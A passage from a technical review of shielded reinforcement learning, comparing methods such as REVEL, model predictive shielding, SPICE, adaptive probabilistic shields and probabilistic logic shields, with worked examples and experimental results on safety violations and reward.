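The network's action therefore goes ahead only if every possible result lies in the invariant. The designer supplies a first symbolic policy and its proof, and REVEL then repeats three steps:

1. *Lift.* A network learns to imitate the current symbolic policy.
2. *Update.* A policy gradient method changes the network to improve performance. This can't make the combined policy unsafe, because $g$ and $\phi$ stay the same.
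3. *Project.* The program looks for a new symbolic policy that behaves as much like the combined policy as possible. It splits a region in two, fits a linear formula to each half and keeps only formulas that it can prove safe. The new symbolic policy comes with a new invariant.

The verification in the last step uses abstract interpretation, which tracks a range guaranteed to contain the true values. If a car's position is between 3 and 4 metres and its speed is between 1 and 2 m/s, its position one second later is between 4 and 6 metres. If the range never includes an unsafe state, the car cannot reach one.

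Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with CPO and with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Neither of these two methods had proofs, and each broke the safety rules in eight of ten tasks. CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run when balancing a pendulum and 673 when following another car, and DDPG averaged 4,956 in a car race. REVEL rules out violations as long as its worst-case model is right, but it still performed about as well as DDPG or better in seven tasks.

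Updating the symbolic policy improved REVEL's performance in four of the ten tasks, by a wide margin in two, compared with a version that kept its first symbolic policy. In the car-following task, the fixed version slowed down early, while REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing. One reason updating didn't help in the other six tasks may be that the projection step is designed to imitate the learner closely, which doesn't ensure that the new invariant permits more than the old one.

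Constructing symbolic policies takes REVEL a lot of computing time, on average 87% of the total in eight of the tasks. In one driving task, updating the network took 16 minutes and constructing the policies took about seven hours. The researchers also had to write a worst-case model of each task by hand, and REVEL does not revise that model as it learns.

### When the backup policy gets in the way

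Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, takes another route, in which nobody has to write down an invariant. Model predictive shielding checks each action by simulation:

1. It predicts the state that the learner's action would lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the simulation ends in a safe resting state, such as a drone hovering clear of all obstacles, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

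A state is recoverable if the backup policy succeeds from it, and the recoverable states together form an invariant. A drone flying at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, so it is recoverable at 12 metres from a wall but not at 8. The backup policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the simulation tests it every time.

A backup policy that can only stop the agent can prevent it from learning. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent whose goal lies behind an obstacle. The agent heads for the goal, the backup policy stops it, and it heads for the goal again, so it gets no experience of steering around the obstacle, as it must to reach the goal. They use the term recovery regret for the future reward lost by taking the backup policy's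 actions instead of the best actions from the same states.

Their dynamic version replaces the stop with a short plan. When the learner's action would lead to an unrecoverable state, a planner searches for the sequence of $n$ actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

and passes only through recoverable states. The sum is the reward along the plan, and $Q$ is the learner's own estimate of what comes after it. Suppose the ways around the left and right of an obstacle look equally good for five steps, but the right one later leads through a puddle that costs reward. The estimate lets the planner choose the left. The agent carries out the first action of the plan and learns from the result, which improves the estimate for the next plan. If the planner finds nothing, the ordinary backup policy takes over.

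Banerjee and colleagues prove that with an ideal planner, the bound on recovery regret shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps planned ahead. At $\gamma = 0.9$, planning five more steps ahead cuts the bound by 41%.

They compared the two versions in 13 simulated tasks, with plans of five steps. The hardest tasks put the goal behind one or two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. One kind of agent could accelerate in any direction, and another drove on two wheels. Some of the results were:

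| Task and agent | Return, ordinary version | Return, dynamic version | Interventions per episode, ordinary | Interventions per episode, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wall, free acceleration | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Two walls, free acceleration | 11.5 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.5 |
| Two thick walls, free acceleration | −0.9 | 13.0 | 239.8 | 24.2 |
| Two thick walls, two wheels | 8.5 | 13.0 | 106.2 | 18.4 |
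| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 6.3 | 7.4 | 144.9 | 105.2 |

With one wall, planning made no difference because the shield rarely intervened. With two thick walls and free acceleration, the ordinary shield kept pushing the agent back out of the first opening, and in most runs the agent never got past it. Interventions often became more frequent during training because the agent explored less and headed straight for the goal, and the shield stopped it again.

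CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TD3 (a successor to DDPG), which have no shield, did worse still. They had negative returns in all eight tasks with moving objects because they learned to stay away from the goal as well as the obstacles. Banerjee and colleagues also ran REVEL on the five tasks without moving objects. It had lower returns than ordinary model predictive shielding in four of them, although its results varied widely between runs.

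Planning does not enlarge the set of states the agent may enter, because the original backup policy still determines which states are recoverable. If a drone could reach its goal only through a place where stopping would get it hit, both versions would keep it out. The dynamic version also needs an exact model without randomness, and each plan took 0.4 seconds in unoptimised code, during which a drone at 10 m/s would travel 4 metres. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines recovery with a statistical model of the motion instead of an exact one.

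### Working out safe actions from a learned model

The agent can also learn the model of its motion while it trains. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) introduced SPICE, which learns to predict a single step and calculates from that prediction which actions are safe. It does this using the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a property of its output. If a program adds 1 to a number and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is that the number is greater than −1.

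In their example, a car must not exceed a speed of 1. After an acceleration $a$, its new speed is $v + 0.1a$, give or take 0.01. The car is at 0.9, and SPICE looks two steps ahead. In the worst case, both errors make the car faster, so the two accelerations must satisfy

$$0.91 + 0.1a_0 \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.92 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 \le 1$$

If the learner proposes $a_0 = 1$, the first condition fails. SPICE picks the closest value that works, $a_0 = 0.9$, since the car can then meet the second condition by braking slightly with $a_1 = -0.1$. This action is close to the one the learner proposed, whereas a backup policy might have applied the brakes fully.

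This check does not use an invariant, so a state can pass even when a violation has become unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 35 metres from a wall, passes a check that covers only the next second, but it needs 40 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s². SPICE also starts without a model and collects its first data without a shield. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig report far fewer violations on average than with purely neural methods and similar performance, but SPICE does not rule violations out.

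### Proofs with room for measurement

Feng and colleagues keep the invariant and let the agent learn some of the numbers in it. In one version of their train example, a commanded acceleration $u$ produces an actual acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$, and the agent knows neither $\theta$ nor $\varphi$. The proof uses a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ and an upper bound $\bar{\varphi}$, so the train can count on a braking rate of

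$$\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$$

Suppose the agent starts with $\underline{\theta} = 0.8$ and $\bar{\varphi} = 0.1$. With $B = 1$, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.7, and the train has to allow 286 metres to stop from 20 m/s. That would have been enough even on the wet leaves. If measurements later raise $\underline{\theta}$ to 0.95 and lower $\bar{\varphi}$ to 0.02, the distance falls to 215 metres. Nobody has to repeat the proof, because it holds for any correct bounds. Better bounds can only make the invariant larger, so any state that was safe under the old bounds is still safe under the new ones.

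The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer caps the total risk, and every update uses up part of that allowance. Once the allowance is used up, the bounds stay fixed and the agent continues to learn within them. The part of the agent that chooses which measurements to combine must not have access to their values, since it could otherwise keep only the most favourable ones.

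Combining measurements is a trade-off if the track's slope varies. Averaging $n$ measurements reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, but measurements from further back on the track are less informative about the current slope. Small batches worked best on irregular tracks with accurate sensors, and large batches worked best on regular tracks with noisy sensors. In both cases, the agent learned a strategy that matched the best hand-written one.

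The experiments compared this shield with one that kept its initial bounds:

| Task | Return without a shield | Return with fixed bounds | Return with updated bounds | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash. In the river task, the robot had to find a bridge using a lamp that lit only a small area. With fixed bounds, it could never establish where crossing was safe, so it learned nothing useful. With updated bounds, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. Exploring to find out what was safe made the rewarding action available.

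The allowed risk in that task was $10^{-7}$ per episode, which adds up to at most 0.08% over the whole of training, or 8,000 episodes of the full 50 steps. This is far stricter than the limits in the tests of probabilistic shields.

An expert still has to choose the form of the unknown part and sometimes help with the proof. The controller may learn the values of $\theta$ and $\varphi$, but it can't learn that they change as the brakes heat up. If they do, bounds based on old measurements can be too optimistic, and the proof no longer guarantees the train's safety.

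## How can an agent explore safely when it does not know its environment?

Feng and colleagues' train only has to learn two numbers, because an expert has already written the equations of its motion. Often no such equations exist, and the designer then faces a circular problem, because a shield requires a model of what each action can lead to, a model requires data, and collecting data safely requires a shield. The agent could explore freely for a while, so that a program can fit a model to its experience and compute a shield from that, but the agent would then be unprotected when it knows least about its environment.

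An agent can also learn the model, the shield and the policy together. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, alternate between learning a Markov decision process from the agent's runs and computing a shield from that process. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (August 2026) test this kind of loop in detail in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

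### Risk estimates with a margin of error

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows the transition graph, which lists the states that can follow each action, but not how likely each of those states is. In the delivery drone example, the designer knows that the wind can push the drone from 4A into the building at 5B, but not how often. The agent also has to start every episode from the same initial state, so it can't test a dangerous situation by jumping to it in a simulator.

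As the agent acts, a program counts the results and builds an interval MDP, a Markov decision process in which each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single number. These bounds give a range for the risk of each action. Suppose an action's probability of leading to an unsafe state is estimated at between 10% and 30%, and the designer's limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower figure and permits it. The agent would have to take the action to get the data that could show which shield is right.

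By default, the shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. Like the shield that Könighofer and colleagues prefer, it ignores risks the agent has already taken.

The paper compares three ways of estimating the probabilities. To see how they differ, suppose an action either ends harmlessly or causes an accident, and the agent has taken it 90 times without an accident.

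- The *point estimate* adds nine imaginary observations of each outcome to the real ones. It puts the chance of an accident at 9/108, or 8.3%, and has no margin of error.
- *PAC intervals* (for "probably approximately correct") contain all the true probabilities at once with 90% confidence. After $n$ tries, the margin around an estimate is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_T)/2n}$, where $\delta_T$ is the share of the permitted error that falls to one transition. If 1,000 uncertain transitions share the 10%, the margin after 90 tries is still 23 percentage points.
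- *Linearly updating intervals* (LUI) start out wide and give the starting interval the weight of ten observations. If the upper bound starts at almost 100%, it falls to 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. When new data contradict the current interval, the old bounds get less weight, so the estimate adapts faster.

Only the PAC intervals come with a statistical guarantee for a limited amount of data. All three estimates converge to the true probabilities if the agent tries every action in every state often enough, but a shield may prevent this. By default, the experiments used a robust shield with LUI estimates, recomputed every 1,000 episodes.

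### How a robust shield locks the agent in

Suppose the drone can pass a tower on the west or the east side. In its first 1,000 episodes, it flies past the west side 200 times and crashes 16 times. It tries the east side three times without a crash. Starting from an interval of almost 0 to 100%, the LUI estimates are then:

| Route | Crashes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 16 in 200 | 7.6% | 12.4% |
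| East | 0 in 3 | 0% | 76.9% |

Neither route is acceptable under a robust shield with a 5% limit, so the shield applies the fallback rule and permits only the west. The drone stops flying east, so the risk estimate for the east does not change. If the true risk there is 1%, the drone will keep taking a route that is eight times as dangerous.

An action can have a high upper bound because it has caused accidents or because the agent has hardly tried it. The robust shield uses only the upper bound, so it treats both cases alike. An optimistic shield would use the lower bounds, which rule out the west and permit the east. The optimistic shield is better if the east is safe, but if the east is deadly, the drone learns this by crashing, and the shield keeps permitting the east until the next update, which may be hundreds of episodes away.

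The robust shield is also less strict at the beginning than its name suggests. Without data, every action that could lead to harm has a worst-case risk of nearly 100%. When all the available actions look equally risky, the fallback rule permits all of them. Brorholt and colleagues report that the first shield relied mostly on this rule.

### What happened in the five environments

The experiments used one environment from earlier research and four that the researchers designed for this problem:

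- In *aircraft*, a plane must keep its vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- In *antlion*, an ant has to get around a predator to reach a goal, and is more likely to slip towards the predator the closer it gets.
- In *sinkholes*, the agent can choose among several goals with different rewards, with holes along the way.
- In *crossroads*, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other earns more but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state.
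- In *gravity*, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are riskier.

The environments have between 202 and 2,000 states. The experiments covered 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. They compared the adaptive shield with an unshielded agent penalized for violations and with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities.

In most environments, the agent with the adaptive shield had about as many violations during training as the agent with the oracle shield, but its reward could be much lower. In *gravity*, the unshielded agent finished with a reward of 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. With the oracle shield, 4.5% of episodes were unsafe and the reward was 19.86. With the default adaptive shield, roughly 4% were unsafe, but the reward was only 8.27. Not knowing the probabilities therefore reduced the reward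 by more than half in this environment, even though the agent had the full transition graph.

The drone's problem at the tower also appeared in *aircraft*, where robust shields produced policies no safer than those from optimistic shields. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early, and the shield kept it on that route because it looked safe compared with states the agent had rarely visited. Learning the other plane's random movements also took a lot of data, so the shield kept relying on the fallback rule.

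Maps of the states the agent visited in single 10,000-episode runs of *antlion* show that the shields narrowed exploration. With robust LUI or PAC estimates, the agent reached the goal along a few thin paths. With the point estimate, it rarely left the area around the start. The agent spread out more widely around its routes when it had no shield or the oracle shield. In the other environments too, the PAC intervals sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to accept any action under the 5% limit.

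The first update improved the model the most, and later ones changed its average error very little. This is partly appropriate, since an agent that avoids the antlion does not need to know exactly how dangerous the neighbouring cells are. The first update also temporarily lowered the agent's reward in three of the environments, because the set of permitted actions changed suddenly and the policy had to adapt.

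Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In *antlion*, updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the final reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%. In *sinkholes*, the same change raised the reward from 57.05 to 78.71, but it also raised the share of unsafe episodes from 3.6% to 5.4%. An early update may commit the agent to whichever route it happened to try first, good or bad.

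### How far ahead the shield looks

The number of steps over which the shield adds up risk had a larger effect in two of the environments. These are the results for the final policies:

| Steps ahead | Reward in *crossroads* | Unsafe episodes | Reward in *gravity* | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
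| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In *crossroads*, the agent makes its only important decision at the first step. A shield that checks 75 steps ahead misses the last quarter of the road and permits the risky choice, so 40.1% of episodes are unsafe. The default of 100 steps is exactly the length of the road, so the shield blocks that choice. This eliminates the unsafe episodes but lowers the reward from 9.57 to 5.12. A designer who didn't know the road's length could easily have chosen 50 steps and seen no sign of a problem until accidents happened.

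In *gravity*, the change is gradual. A 5% limit over six steps lets the agent take a similar risk repeatedly, while the same limit over 200 steps rules out nearly every checkpoint. *Aircraft* episodes last only 20 steps, so looking more than 20 steps ahead makes no difference.

### Random steps outside the shield

Brorholt and colleagues let an agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps where its epsilon-greedy choice is random, so that it can escape a poor route. On those steps, the agent picks from all actions, not just those the shield permits.

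The researchers compared this with a version that restricted the random choices to permitted actions. Once the restricted agent had found one permitted route, it generally stopped trying anything new. This made little difference in some environments because that route was good enough, but in *antlion* and *gravity* it kept the agent from finding better ones.

During these random steps, the agent gives up the shield's protection to gather data. In an episode of 100 steps, it takes five unprotected actions on average. At the tower, if the drone chooses its side at random on 5% of flights, about 25 flights in every 1,000 go east. If the true risk in the east is 1%, the upper bound for the east falls below the one for the west after about 5,000 episodes. The drone can then switch to the safer side, but it will probably have crashed once in the east by then.

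But the random choice also includes actions that the data have already shown to be dangerous. If the east side were always fatal, the drone would keep crashing there about 25 times in every 1,000 episodes, however certain the estimate had become. Brorholt and colleagues suggest favouring states and actions the agent has rarely tried, which would avoid much of this needless repetition. They also suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it over time. With either change, the agent could learn more from its accidents, but it would still have some, as expected from the argument about prior knowledge.

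### When the agent sees only its surroundings

In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) require less advance knowledge than the full transition graph. Their agent has a temporal-logic task, a rough and possibly wrong idea of how its actions move it, and a view of which nearby states are safe. They compare it to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off briefly, lands, and hovers a little longer each time.

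The method combines two learners. An optimistic one uses Q-learning to find the policy most likely to complete the task, and a pessimistic one limits its choices as follows:

1. It looks at the states within a fixed distance, such as two moves.
2. For each action, it uses the current estimate of the agent's movements to calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps, assuming that the agent makes the worst possible choices after that action.
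3. It rules out every action whose risk reaches a critical probability.
4. On the first visit to a state, it permits only the action with the lowest risk. With more visits, it permits more actions and looks fewer steps ahead.

The set of permitted choices, which the researchers call *safe padding*, therefore grows with experience. The worst-case assumption in step 2 keeps the agent away from danger, which gives some protection even when the agent's model of its movements is wrong. For example, if a robot has never slipped, its model may rule out slipping, but a slip of one cell does no harm if the robot stays two cells from the edge.

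They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid where the robot had to cross a bridge between unsafe cells. On 15% of moves, it ended up in a random neighbouring cell or stayed where it was, although it began with the belief that every move would succeed. Without the padding, 36.48% of 500 learning episodes ended in an unsafe cell. With the padding none did, and the robot needed 170 episodes to learn the task instead of 500. In *Pac-Man*, the share of episodes in which a ghost caught the agent fell from 52.69% to 10.77%, and the share of wins rose from 47.31% to 89.23%. (The paper also states that the first win without padding took 80,000 episodes, which is hard to reconcile with winning almost half of 20,000.)

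The perfect score on the grid is partly due to tuning. Hasanbeig and colleagues set the critical probability at 82% because the robot's moves succeeded 85% of the time, and they advise a more cautious value for an unknown environment. Such a value might have kept the robot off the bridge, which was the only way to the goal. Their guarantees cover what the agent learns in the long run but do not limit the number of accidents before then.

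### Shielding with imagined futures

An agent that sees only the screen of a video game has no list of states or map of its surroundings. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) requires only that someone label each state the agent reaches as safe or unsafe. The agent learns everything else, including a *world model*, a neural network that compresses what the agent observes and predicts what will follow each action. The experiments used DreamerV3, an existing world model.

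Before each action, the shield uses the world model to simulate 512 possible futures. Each simulation runs for 15 steps, and another network estimates the danger over the next 15. The action goes ahead if at least 99% of these futures contain no violation. Otherwise a backup policy takes over. The agent has to learn this policy too, by practising in the world model with the sole aim of avoiding violations.

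The 99% requirement is meant to ensure that the true chance of staying safe is at least 90%, with the difference as a margin for error. A theorem in the paper supports this if the world model is accurate enough. For a check over 30 steps, the model may misplace at most 0.3% of the probability when it predicts the next state from any given state. Even then, 512 simulations give only about 75% confidence that the estimate is within the margin. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the accuracy condition is strong and the method offers few guarantees early in training, because the agent learns every part from scratch.

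They trained agents on five Atari games for 10 million steps each:

| Game | Violations without a shield | Violations with a shield | Best score without a shield | Best score with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
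| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

Violations fell in every game, and the best score rose or stayed about the same. A version of the agent that used a Lagrangian penalty instead of a shield did worse, with more violations than the plain agent in the racing game *Enduro* and in *Kung-Fu Master*. But each result comes from a single run, so some of the differences could be due to luck. In *Enduro*, an older algorithm without a shield crashed less often (108,000 times) and scored slightly higher. The researchers also point out that avoiding violations tends to help the score in these games, which may not be true elsewhere.

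The best case had more than 10,000 violations, which would be far too many for a physical robot. While the world model is poor, the shield can approve a fatal action because none of the imagined futures contains the danger. The backup policy trains in the same model, so it is likely to be wrong about the same situations.

ADVICE, which Bethell and colleagues proposed in 2024, also works without a model written in advance. As Brorholt and colleagues describe it, the system learns its shield with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and adjusts the safety threshold during a later phase of reinforcement learning. A shield learned from examples can't protect the agent while the agent is collecting the first ones.

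### Learning the cost instead of the model

An agent can also learn only how much harm to expect, without predicting the next state. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does this for tasks where the expected total cost must stay within a budget. At the start, the agent knows nothing about the environment except the budget, but it observes the cost of each step.

ProSh attaches the remaining budget to the state, much as the earlier shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attached a risk allowance. Where that shield used known probabilities, ProSh uses a *backup critic*, a network that estimates the lowest expected cost the agent can still achieve after each action. If the agent's plan would exceed the budget, the shield mixes it with the action that the critic rates as safest. Suppose the remaining budget is 5, the plan has an expected cost of 8, and the safest action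 has an expected cost of 2. Leaving out discounting, the shield replaces the plan with the safest action with probability

$$\lambda = \frac{8-5}{8-2} = 0.5$$

and the expected cost is then $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$.

This calculation is only as good as the critic. Let $\Delta$ be the critic's largest error for any action in any state, $x_0$ the starting budget and $\gamma$ the discount factor for costs. If the starting budget is large enough for the critic to consider it achievable, then

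$$\text{expected cost} \;\le\; x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound, while the budgets in the experiments were 5 and 10. The error can be much larger at the start of training, so the bound guarantees very little then. A designer can leave a safety margin by starting with a smaller budget, but the right margin depends on the error, which the designer does not yet know.

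To improve the critic, the agent switches to its backup policy partway through some episodes. This provides data on how well that policy can avoid costs from the situations the agent actually gets into. The backup policy's actions count as safe according to the critic's estimates, but the data are meant to correct those same estimates.

The researchers tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. In two tasks with a speed limit, its average cost stayed within the budget throughout training. In two others, where a robot had to circle inside a boundary, the average cost stayed within the budget only after a few steps. The hardest tasks required the robot to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. In one of these, ProSh's cost was below the limit on average but varied enough between runs to exceed it. The researchers count every algorithm in that task as unsafe except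 PPO-Saute, which received almost no reward. CPO and FOCOPS received more reward than ProSh in the goal tasks but exceeded the limit more often. ProSh therefore offered a good compromise between cost and reward. The paper's abstract claims that ProSh guarantees safety during training, but this holds only once the critic is accurate.

### Where the first data come from

These experiments use different tasks and define violations differently, so their results don't show which method is safest. All the methods share a weakness early in training, when they rely on estimates that the agent has barely begun to correct. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting with recorded data or expert demonstrations, which would give the shield data to use before the agent first acts.

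The choice between robust and optimistic shields would still matter if they used interval estimates. The intervals would be narrow on the routes the expert prefers and wide everywhere else. A robust shield would therefore hold the agent to those routes, much as Kosoy's agent keeps to actions it has seen its mentor take. An optimistic shield would let the agent leave those routes, and the agent might run into a danger the expert had known to avoid.

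## What if the symbols are uncertain or the rules are wrong?

A shield is of little use, even with exact transition probabilities, if the camera gives it the wrong cell. Many of the experiments above avoided this problem by reading the symbols directly from a simulator. A real drone must rely on its sensors, and its designer may also have chosen the wrong predicates or written the wrong rule.

### Three kinds of fault

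Suppose the delivery drone has to keep a fixed distance from buildings. Its shield can fail in three ways, and each can either put the drone in danger or keep it from exploring:

| Fault | How it causes danger | How it limits exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong truth value | the camera misses a glass wall, and the drone flies into it | the camera takes a shadow for a wall, and the shield blocks a clear route |
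| Missing predicate (none for wind) | a distance that suits calm days leads to crashes on windy ones | a distance that suits windy days blocks safe routes on calm ones |
| Wrong rule | a distance of one cell is too small in any weather | a distance of five cells closes every street |

A better camera helps only when symbols have the wrong truth values. If the vocabulary has no symbol for wind, changing the distance in the rule doesn't help much either, because the same distance still applies in all weather.

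After a crash, the flight records can help identify the fault. If the camera reported an empty cell where there was a wall, a symbol's truth value was wrong. If all the symbols were right, the designer can look for flights without a crash in which they had the same values. Many such flights suggest that chance or a missing predicate made the difference. If there are none, the rule is probably too loose.

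A shield that is too strict provides no such evidence, because the agent never takes the blocked action.

Sensor errors also come in two kinds, misses and false alarms. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes each sensor by its sensitivity, the share of true facts that it reports as true, and its specificity, the share of false facts that it reports as false. Both are 0.99 in one of the paper's examples. Suppose a drone with such a sensor checks 1,000 cells, of which 20 contain buildings. If the errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of missing at least one building. It also reports about ten buildings that don't exist, so a third of its alarms are false. False alarms that come and go merely delay the drone, but a shadow that the camera always mistakes for a building keeps the route closed.

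### Weighting actions by their safety

An ordinary shield needs every fact to be true or false, so a program has to round uncertain readings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent whose sensors estimate the probabilities of fire in the four neighbouring cells as 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Rounding turns the 0.6 into a certain fire and the 0.4 into no fire.

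A probabilistic logic shield calculates how likely an action is to be safe when facts and rules are uncertain. The designer writes the safety rules in ProbLog, a programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities. For example, a car's camera may give a probability of 0.8 that an obstacle is ahead, and a rule may assign a probability of 0.9 to a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating then leads to a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it is safe with probability 0.28.

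The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that action's probability of being safe. It then divides by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\;\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\;\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Here is the calculation for three actions:

| Action | Original policy | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded policy |
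|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| turn | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| brake | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The products add up to 0.43, which is the chance that the original policy picks a safe action. The shield raises this chance to 0.81. Yang and colleagues prove that, by the program's own estimates, the reweighting never makes a policy less safe. But it rules out an action only if its estimated chance of being safe is exactly zero, and here the car still accelerates 14% of the time.

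Training can also undo the reweighting. If accelerating earns a lot of reward, training may raise its probability in the original policy to 0.99. If the other two actions keep the same ratio to each other, the shielded car then accelerates 91% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training objective, equal to the negative logarithm of the shielded policy's safety. This penalty works much like the logic loss for temporal formulas. In all six of their test settings with noisy sensors, a penalty weight of 5 led to lower returns and more violations than a weight of 1.

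The program estimates the safety of every available action, including those the agent doesn't take. The agent can therefore use the penalty to learn that an action is dangerous without trying it. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives each agent in a group its own shield of this kind and also adds the logical constraints to methods that learn action values.

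### Tests with noisy sensors

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three games, each in two versions. In *Stars*, the agent collects stars and must avoid fires that stay in place. In *Pacman*, the fires move. In *Car Racing*, a car must stay off the grass. The researchers compared the method with PPO and with a shield by Hunt and colleagues that rejects actions outright. The noisy sensors were neural networks that estimated from images where the fires or the grass were. This table shows the violations during training, on a scale where 1 is the top of the range for that game:

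| Game | PPO | Rejecting shield, perfect sensors | Probabilistic shield, perfect sensors | Rejecting shield, noisy sensors | Probabilistic shield, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stars*, reliable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| *Stars*, random slips | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| *Pacman*, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| *Pacman*, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
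| *Car Racing*, smooth track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| *Car Racing*, winding track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The probabilistic shield usually did better than the rejecting one, but this may have little to do with noise, because its average was lower by about the same amount with noisy sensors (0.23) as with perfect ones (0.24). Yang and colleagues claim that rounding the readings harms safety, yet the rejecting shield did about as well with rounded readings as with perfect ones. These results better fit another of their arguments, that a learner with a rejecting shield updates its policy as if the shield weren't there, while the probabilistic shield is part of the policy being trained.

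The noise was also very mild. The sensors were more than 99% accurate on 100 test examples, and they stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. But even a perfect score on 100 examples is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

*Car Racing* shows the effect of a missing predicate. The shield's sensors detect grass ahead, to the left and to the right, but no predicate represents the car's speed or how far it will slide. Even with perfect sensors, the rejecting shield led to more violations than having no shield. Yang and colleagues explain that when the sensors leave out something important, the agent has to act a little unsafely to learn. They also tried a rejecting shield that accepted any action on a fixed share of steps. On both tracks, violations were lowest when that share was half.

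### When a safe action looks fatal

A probabilistic shield can also underestimate how safe an action is. Suppose the policy gives two moves equal probability, but the shield gives one a safety estimate of 1 and the other, which is actually harmless, an estimate of 0.001. The shielded agent then picks the harmless move about once in 1,000 visits. For the agent to pick it half the time, the original policy would have to favour it by 1,000 to 1, but the safety penalty pushes the policy away from it. If the estimate is exactly zero, the agent never tries the move.

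The sensors and rules stay fixed in these experiments, so even a successful trial would not correct the estimate. The agent can only learn that the move earns reward.

A designer could set a minimum estimate of, say, 0.05. The agent would then try the move on about 5% of visits, and a program could use the results to correct the sensor. But the agent would try moves that really are fatal just as often. Choosing between robust and optimistic shields involves the same tradeoff, except that there the uncertainty is about the transition probabilities instead of the symbols.

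### Measuring the sensor's errors first

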